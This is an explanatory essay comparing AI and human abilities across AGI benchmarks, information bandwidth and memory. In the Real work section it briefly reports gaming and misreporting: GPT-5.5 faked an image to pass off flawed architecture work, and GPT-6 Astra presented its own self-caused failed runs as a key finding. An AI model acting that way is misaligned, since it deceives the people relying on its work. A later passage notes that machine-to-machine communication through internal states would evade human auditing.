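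Researchers call a pattern like GPT-5's a jagged profile because the system is well above human level at some tasks and well below at others. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero on all three parts of the test for storing new long-term memories: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or event, and repeating something exactly after a delay.

The total is an arithmetic mean. It adds the ten results, each as a percentage, and divides by ten. A geometric mean multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, so one very low result pulls the whole score down. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous, because mental abilities depend on one another and a strength in one cannot replace another that is missing. Reworking GPT-5's profile shows how much the choice matters:

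| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 as tested | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% and nothing else changed | 60% | 54% |

Giving the system part of the memory it lacks raises its arithmetic mean by only three points, but raises its geometric mean from zero to more than half of human level.

Fourati did not want a score that collapses completely, and so replaced the zero with a floor of one-millionth. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but the figure owes a lot to the floor. A floor of one-thousandth, which is no less reasonable, would have given about 31%. Fourati then used a formula that covers a whole family of means:

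M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten results. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and becomes even stricter when p is negative. Averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati points out that GPT-5's best version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason for percentages from two different tests to agree.

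Neither mean is correct for every purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot separate questions hardly needs it to remember anything, and the arithmetic mean describes that use fairly well. But an employee who forgot every conversation overnight would be nearly useless in many jobs, even if their other skills were strong. The geometric mean also has a technical weakness, because the result depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but that included a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean to combine the parts of the reasoning score, it fell to 19%.

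Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing each ability only once. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however fast it is. But Reynolds's own illustrative weights would lower memory storage from 10% to 7% of the total and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%. Reynolds bases these weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with overall intelligence in people. Since nearly all people have a working long-term memory, such data can't show what happens to a mind without one.

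Reynolds's other proposal, to repeat the tests, is more useful. A system might score 70% for reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, and a single session would not reveal this. The general difficulty, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis described in a 2021 chapter for the OECD, is that people who design tests for humans assume that test-takers have the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner does not check, for example, whether a student who has just passed an exam will remember taking it.

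### A profile in place of a score

DeepMind's framework of March 2026 does not average scores across abilities, so it does not have to settle how to average them. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their abilities, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of the ten and would report it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

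The tests would be private, so that no system could have seen the answers in training, and an independent body would check the tests and the results. Each faculty would have several tasks that vary in format and difficulty. The system's profile would show its rank within the human comparison sample for each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median in even one of the ten faculties to struggle with some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would, in their view, match at least half of the sample across the board. This understates the achievement, because well under half of people are above the median in all ten. The share would be only one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, though it is larger in practice because people who do well in one tend to do well in others. Burnell and colleagues also describe a much higher standard, the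 99th percentile in all ten.

This is a better design than a single score, but Burnell and colleagues presented it without results, and the profiles they drew are of imaginary systems. When they announced the framework, they said that good tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half the list. They offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of these abilities.

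### Learning an unfamiliar game

As Aguilera Briones explains, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. By this definition, a chess engine has almost no intelligence despite its great skill, and Chollet does not think performance is the right thing to measure.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words. The system has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment responds, and plan its actions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score.

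The 37-point gap came from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. A model needs many separate requests to finish a level. The standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, did not keep Astra's reasoning state between requests, so the model presumably had to reconstruct much of what it had already worked out. The alternative harness kept that state, so Astra could continue from its earlier thinking.

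The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product that preserves its reasoning. Using the higher score also fits Burnell and colleagues' advice to test whole systems, including their tools. With its reasoning preserved, Astra can learn unfamiliar environments of this type about as well as people can. This is a striking advance on GPT-5, which less than a year earlier had scored zero for inferring a hidden rule from feedback. But ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model still has the skill the following week, the other ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

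### Real work

Measuring Nilsson's fraction across a whole economy would take thousands of trials, but two recent projects attempt something similar for computer work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

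The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index began. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects before the American government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. Such tests also need human evaluators, since an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and an evaluator had to open its actual 3D model to find that it was flawed.

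The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. The first round took place in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results against the same checklist they would use for a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

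The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing grade, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at those that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

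Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee acceptable work.

Partial credit makes these results look better than they would on Nilsson's test, which counts only jobs that a machine does acceptably. Removing one task, making basic charts, made them look worse. Epoch dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt and Epoch had begun to automate that step. If a test drops every task that models master, it will show them failing however much they improve. The tasks also came from a single research organisation, so the results are little evidence of how models would do in accountancy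 or sales.

### The claims of 2026

Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both their companies profit from the belief that AGI is here. Aguilera Briones argues that such an interest makes someone a poor choice to set the public standard, even though it doesn't make their claim false.

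The claims are easiest to defend if AGI requires only breadth. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used that definition in 2023, and by it AGI had arrived three years before Astra. That doesn't fit Brockman's suggestion that people may look back on this period as the time AGI was created. He has a better argument if AGI requires the ability to learn new tasks, because ARC-AGI-3 shows a real change in that ability. His own company's charter supports him less, because it defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Neither the freelance projects nor Epoch's tasks show AI doing that, and Astra fell short of Epoch's standard.

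AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. For some, including Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had tested Astra directly. The scores it collected were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar but smaller imbalance, with Astra setting a record in mathematics but trailing Fable 5.1 in programming.

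AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, appeared within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with both steps would repeat the mistake of treating MIRI's "Kludge AI" as one general mind.

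Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was more cautious about Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

Mollick's evidence came from projects he gave Fable 5.2. The model turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console at the first attempt, without public instructions. It also wrote an economics paper estimating that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but he judged it unpublishable as it stood. It ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis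 and never cut anything. When he asked for a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself. These are one user's impressions, but Epoch's checklist results also suggest that the remaining weakness is in judging whether the work is any good.

Yann LeCun raised a different objection in November. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can, even though car companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old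 child (NDTV, 2026).

A teenager learning to drive has already had 17 years of training, as one person replied, but those years contain about 100,000 waking hours. A billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much. Another person pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but these cars are not level 5, and the system that drives them is not the one that proves theorems.

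LeCun's point about robots may be weakening faster. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In Anthropic's demonstrations, robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. These results are evidence of breadth, but they still fall far short of what an eight-year-old can do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

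LeCun's objection is still relevant to definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills, as most do. Driving, unlike roofing, takes little strength or dexterity. The difficult part is seeing what is happening and predicting what other people will do, which is cognitive work. His comparison of learning times also applies to any task, physical or not.

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a strong version of the claim that AGI has arrived against several types of definition. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a profile of abilities or on learning efficiency. For economic definitions, there was a lack of evidence about whether AI could replace workers. Results from 2026 have strengthened the case for the claim under the learning definitions and supplied some of the missing economic evidence, which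 so far counts against the claim.

| What AGI has to do | Evidence by late 2026 | Who is right on this definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle many tasks that nobody trained it for | Chatbots could do this in 2023 | Brockman and Huang, though three years late |
| Learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as people | Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved | Brockman and Huang, for short tasks like these |
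| Match most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Fable 5.2 comes close but misses faults in its own work | Mollick |
| Match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for memory storage | The sceptics, unless newer models have closed every gap |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Fable 5 completed 16.1% of freelance projects, and no model met Epoch's standard | The sceptics |
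| Learn any ordinary job, including physical ones, about as fast as a person | No robot or car does this | LeCun |

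## Communication: how fast people and machines exchange information

Two systems can be equally good at a task but differ greatly in how fast they share what they know. A person has to say, write or demonstrate what they have learned, while one computer can send another billions of bits per second. A channel's bandwidth is the amount of information it carries per second. Machines have far more bandwidth than people do, but the most striking figures for the difference compare unlike things.

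### Measuring a human information rate

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, work out the rate for a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. With five characters to a word, the typist makes ten keystrokes per second. If 32 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, for a total of 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, an estimate Claude Shannon made in 1951. The typist's rate is therefore:

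2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

This is the same quantity as the surprisal that a language model is trained to reduce. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister explained it more intuitively to The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

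In measuring how fast people and machines exchange information, only differences that change the result count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, uses typing as an example. Pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

Slow fingers do not explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second, before the hands had to do most of their work. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

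| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10 bits per second" is therefore an order of magnitude, and some activities run several times faster.

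The senses take in far more information per second than people express through behaviour. One cone cell, a light receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round the total for the senses to a billion, or 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

The size of that ratio depends on where one measures the input. *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015) gives figures of about 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and only 10⁴ reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. On those figures, most of the reduction happens before the signal reaches the cortex. The cortex then has to reduce it by a factor of about 1,000 to get to 10 bits per second, which is still a large factor but much less mysterious than 100 million.

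### What the critics dispute

The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published the objection. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

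Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that the brain absorbs far more than people can report. They answered it with experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself to match. Even if the cortex adapted perfectly, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply about what the brain learns from experience, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point about controlling a body from moment to moment.

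The dispute matters less for communication, because Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories and calls that part of the argument "pretty airtight". It matters more for robots, because a machine can write faster than any person without matching what a person's nervous system does on a flight of stairs.

The rate at which people process information also varies with the task. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. They separated the movements people planned by predicting the target's path from the corrections they made when the target moved unexpectedly. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, with higher rates for less predictable targets. Earlier experiments, in which people chose between a few options, had suggested that the rate was the same regardless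 of difficulty. Lam and Zénon's result suggests that people process information at near 10 bits per second when a task demands it and at a lower rate when it doesn't, to save effort.

If the limit comes from thinking, a better connection to the brain will not remove it. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he considers fingers too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through a Neuralink implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no neural engineering can overcome the limit.

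The brain interfaces that Zheng and Meister describe are slower than speaking or using the hands. One from 2021 decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 decoded intended speech at up to 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for pointing with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain interface. These devices can greatly help paralysed people, but there is no sign yet that they offer healthy people a faster way to communicate. They are too slow to show how fast the brain itself could send information.

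### The rate of speech

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured the information rate of speech in 17 languages from nine language families. They recorded 170 native speakers reading translations of the same 15 short texts, about 240,000 syllables in all, and counted syllables per second. They then estimated the bits per syllable in each language from separate collections of written text, and multiplied the two figures to get the information rate in bits per second.

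Languages differ considerably in how much information each syllable carries and how fast people speak them. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0, and individual speakers' average speeds ranged from 4.3 to 9.1 syllables per second. But people tend to speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, so information rates differ less, averaging 39 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues suggest that a dense language spoken fast would overload speakers and listeners, while a sparse language spoken slowly would waste their time.

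Zheng and Meister estimate that English speech carries only 13 bits per second, based on 160 words per minute at 1 bit per character, compared with the 39 reported by Coupé and colleagues. The difference comes from how they measure information rather than from the speed of talking. Coupé and colleagues accounted for how well each syllable predicts the next one within a word, but not for grammar, meaning or subject. When a listener can guess the next word from the sense of the sentence, that word carries less information than its syllables suggest. The figure of 39 is useful for comparing languages, but 13 is probably closer to what an English listener learns per second.

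Reading is somewhat faster. Xie and Alanwar give an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character. At that speed, a book of 100,000 words takes seven hours to read.

### Hinton's argument about copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks digital systems have an advantage that people could not gain by talking faster. Copies of one network can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) imagines thousands of identical digital agents doing this by averaging what each has learned.

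Suppose N copies start with the same weights, w. Each reads different text and works out how it would change its weights to predict that text better. Call these changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. The copies send one another their changes, and all of them adopt the same new weights:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Every copy now benefits from text that only one of them has read. The copies can instead send their changed weights and average them, with the same result. Developers already train large models in much this way, with many processors working on different parts of the data and pooling their changes at every step. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton gives this sharing as one reason that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

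People cannot pass on knowledge by copying the changes in one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil has to adjust their own brain until it can produce similar ones. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

A fast data-centre link carries 400 billion bits per second, about ten billion times as many as speech, which carries 39. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The link could send them all in 40 seconds, while speech would take about 13,000 years. In a podcast excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton assumes an exchange of about a trillion bits, or one per weight, which would take 2.5 seconds over the link and about 800 years by speech.

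### What the 13,000 years leave out

The ratio is correct for moving bits, but the number of bits in the weights a copy sends doesn't measure how much knowledge it shares. Suppose a copy learns only a ten-digit telephone number in a day. That is 33 bits of knowledge, which a person can pass on in a few seconds, but the copy still sends 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if it shares all its weights.

A fairer comparison counts what the copies could have learned. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so by Shannon's estimate it carries about 4 bits. If a thousand copies read a million tokens each, they take in at most about 4 billion bits of new information between them. A person speaking English at 13 bits per second would need about ten years without a break to convey that much, which is still a huge disadvantage but far less than 13,000 years.

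The machines' advantage comes from dividing the work of learning and sharing the results. Sending the text the copies read over the 400-gigabit link would take a hundredth of a second, much less time than sending the weights, but each copy would then have to train on all of it. If the copies share weight changes instead, each can train on part of the text and still gain what the others learned. A person who received a billion tokens of text would have to read all of it, which would take six years without a break at 238 words per minute.

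The limit can be much lower when copies learn from rewards. If a program marks each attempt only as right or wrong, the mark supplies at most one bit. Turing made a similar point about a pupil who learns from punishments. A thousand copies can learn faster by making a thousand attempts at once, but each attempt still supplies no more than one bit.

Averaging also shrinks changes that only a few copies make. If only one copy in a thousand changes a particular weight, the average keeps a thousandth of that change. Larger steps or repeated training can make up for this, but what one copy learns may then damage what another has learned.

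The method also requires matching networks. Suppose two small networks both recognise animals. In one, the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks work, but averaging them produces two units that each respond weakly to both animals. Networks from different companies usually differ in size and layout as well, so their weights cannot be paired for averaging. Copies of the same network can also stop matching if they train separately for long enough.

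A network can still pass skills to one that doesn't match it by producing examples for the second network to imitate. This is closer to human education, but Huan and colleagues found that imitation can damage the second network's other skills.

Finally, Hinton's argument applies to networks during training. A typical chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so thousands of copies may each work out the same solution for different users without it being transferred to the others.

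### Agents that exchange text

AI agents that work in teams mostly communicate by writing messages, as people do. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second sends about 400 bits per second. That is ten times Coupé and colleagues' figure for speech, or about 30 times the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister's method gives. The second comparison is better because it measures both rates the same way. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 can carry at most 17 bits, and only if every token is equally likely, which would make the message gibberish. The 400-gigabit link that carries the text could handle a billion times the agent's 400 bits per second.

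Models have a larger speed advantage over people in reading than in writing, because a model must generate tokens one after another but can process many tokens of a prompt at the same time. At 10,000 tokens per second, it would read the 100,000-word book in about 13 seconds instead of seven hours.

Signal speed has little to do with how fast people and machines exchange information. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, give 120 metres per second as the top speed of human nerves. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts signals in computers in the range of 10⁸ metres per second, nearly a million times faster. Yet the agent above writes only about 30 times as fast as a person talks. It takes 10 milliseconds to produce each token because the computer has to move and multiply billions of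 numbers. A signal could travel 1,000 kilometres in that time. People also spend most of their reaction time on processing. Ten of Lam and Zénon's 11 participants took about a quarter of a second to respond to the target, while a nerve signal at top speed covers the metre or so from eye to hand in less than a hundredth of a second.

Zheng and Meister conclude from the growth of computing power that machines will excel at any task people now do. They point out that StarCraft programs may compete against people in tournaments only if organisers slow them to a human rate of action. But a faster system can still make bad decisions, and the cars that LeCun complained about already have enough bandwidth.

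Korteling and colleagues expected few misunderstandings between AI systems, because direct connections would make them parts of one system. They gave the example of two self-driving vehicles approaching a crossroads. They may be right about vehicles that share one program and exchange exact positions, but AI agents that write to each other in English can leave out something important or misread a vague instruction, as human coworkers do.

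A message works only if both sides attach similar meanings to its words. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook in which each word is an index and the content is in the reader's head. This makes language compact, since "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, but meaning is lost when the codebooks differ. Research they cite found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared theirs. Two copies of the same model have the same codebook, so messages between them should lose less meaning than messages between two people or two different models.

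Models that exchange information in words lose whatever the words leave out. Xie and Alanwar describe tests in which a model writes a caption for a picture, draws a new picture from the caption, and repeats the process. The pictures drift from the original within a few rounds for some models but stay close to it for others.

### Passing internal states

Xie and Alanwar give two separate reasons for the form of human language. People have separate brains with no shared memory, so they need a code made of distinct symbols that survives noise. They also think slowly, so the code runs at tens of bits per second. A machine that talks to people still shares no memory with them, but it isn't limited by slow thinking. Two machines talking to each other may avoid both constraints.

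In a hackathon demonstration in early 2025, two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was also an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. The switch replaced one way of encoding words as sound with another. Communicating without words at all would be a larger change.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and uses that list to choose the next token. Writing down only the chosen token discards nearly all of the list. Suppose the list has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each. One state takes 128,000 bits, compared with about 4 for the token. An agent sending 100 states per second would send 12.8 million bits per second, which an ordinary home connection can carry.

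The caution about weights also applies to sending internal states. A model calculates its internal state from the text in its context window, so an identical copy with the same text could calculate the same state itself. Receiving the state would save the copy computation but give it no new information. Sending states is more useful when the sender has read a thousand pages that the receiver hasn't, because the states may preserve details that a short summary would omit.

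Xie and Alanwar cite encouraging work in which models that reason through internal states, without turning each step into words, beat models that reason in words on several tasks. Each model passed states to itself, which is easier than passing them to another model because the same network writes and reads them. Two different models would need a translator between their states. Building one may be feasible because, as models get larger, they become more alike in which pieces of data they represent as similar, even when one model works with images and the other with text.

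Xie and Alanwar conclude that models should use language to communicate with people but need not use it as their internal representation. They acknowledge that models that don't use language internally would be harder to audit. A supervisor can read a message that one agent sends another in English, even if it doesn't reveal everything behind the agent's decision, but would need special tools to interpret a stream of 8,000-number lists.

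### Whether agents gain from saying more

More communication helps a team only if one member has something that another lacks and can use. Scientific papers are a good test because they leave out failed experiments and most of the practical detail. This suits human readers with limited time, but researchers have tried giving AI agents a fuller package that includes a record of the paths explored, the raw evidence and code that runs. According to Xie and Alanwar, this raised the agents' accuracy on questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%. The extra detail helped less with reproducing results, where the agents' success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

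Extra messages also give every agent more to read. If ten agents each send a 500-token report to all the others, each has 4,500 tokens to read per round. With a hundred agents, each has 49,500, which take up space in the context window that the task itself may need. A coordinator can shorten the reports, but this again drops details. Copies of one model that have read the same material have little new information to exchange beyond the results of whatever they tried separately.

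## Memory: capacity, recall and copying

Unlike a person, a language model can take in several books at once, and a company can copy everything the model has learned onto another computer. But the model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so it doesn't keep what it learns while people are using it.

### Working memory and context windows

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as a telephone number between hearing it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse the items or group them. An item, or chunk, can be any familiar unit, so most people can repeat FBI, CIA, BBC and NHS after one hearing, though few can repeat the same letters run together as FBICIABBCNHS. In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020),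 Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest giving an AGI a similar short-term memory, with room for only two or three items, to keep it from far outperforming people.

Today's models have no such limit. OpenAI gives Astra a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, and users can fill 922,000 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini each have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google Cloud's *Long context*. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, the length of seven or eight 100,000-word books.

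A context window is more like a pile of open books than like human working memory, which limits how many things a person can combine in one step. People can also consult books, though only a page at a time, so comparing a million tokens with four chunks is not quite fair. A fairer comparison of models with people requires knowing how much of the window a model can actually use.

Models have become very good at finding things in long conversations. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a conversation contains eight answers to the same request, such as eight poems on one subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

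Combining many items is harder than finding one. In another test, the model must answer questions about many small items taken together, all joined into one document. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's performance on this test begins to degrade at about 40,000 tokens, or 4% of its context window. A person could keep far fewer items in mind, but would probably tally them on paper.

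Models also become less accurate on long chains of deduction well before their context windows are full. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to guessing at 22. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens while making them harder. Several leading models did well on the basic versions, but all of them did much worse on the harder ones.

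Input length may matter less than task difficulty, even near the top of the range. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about networks of linked facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens, 64% at 500,000 and 60% at 922,000, a decline small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length, so its main difficulty was probably the reasoning.

### Why accuracy falls as the window fills

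Older and smaller models do worse with more text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, and every one was less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the drop to length itself. Five models did between 13.9% and 85% worse on longer inputs, even though they could retrieve the relevant passages perfectly. Putting those passages immediately before the question did not prevent the drop. Performance improved when the model recited the passages before solving the problem, which turned a long task into a short one.

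*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes recall failures in long texts to similar statements that compete for the model's attention. To choose each token, a model divides its attention among the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The code for the blue locker is 4417" and a user asks for that code. A hundred pages about the weather take little attention away from that sentence, but two hundred sentences about other lockers take a lot.

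Four of the five small models tested were 97–100% accurate with neutral filler. Replacing the filler with sentences of the same form as the correct one reduced accuracy to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' loss, while length explained 2–8%.

The paper also questions the common practice of masking filler from the model to isolate the effect of length. Masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could attend to it. This weakens the case that length itself harms accuracy, but the largest of the five models had only 3 billion parameters, and looking up one sentence is simpler than the mathematics and programming tasks in the 2025 experiments.

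### How much a brain can store

Estimates of human long-term memory differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands because they measure different things. The largest starts from the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has about 10¹⁴ of them, and Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, reports Zheng and Meister's assumption that the strength of each can store about 5 bits:

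10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits = 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes

Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume one bit per synapse, which gives an upper bound of 10¹⁴ bits on the brain's storage space, not an estimate of how much a person remembers. They point out that synapses are not completely independent of one another. Synapses also support seeing, walking and many other functions besides memory. In 1950, Turing quoted a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower end.

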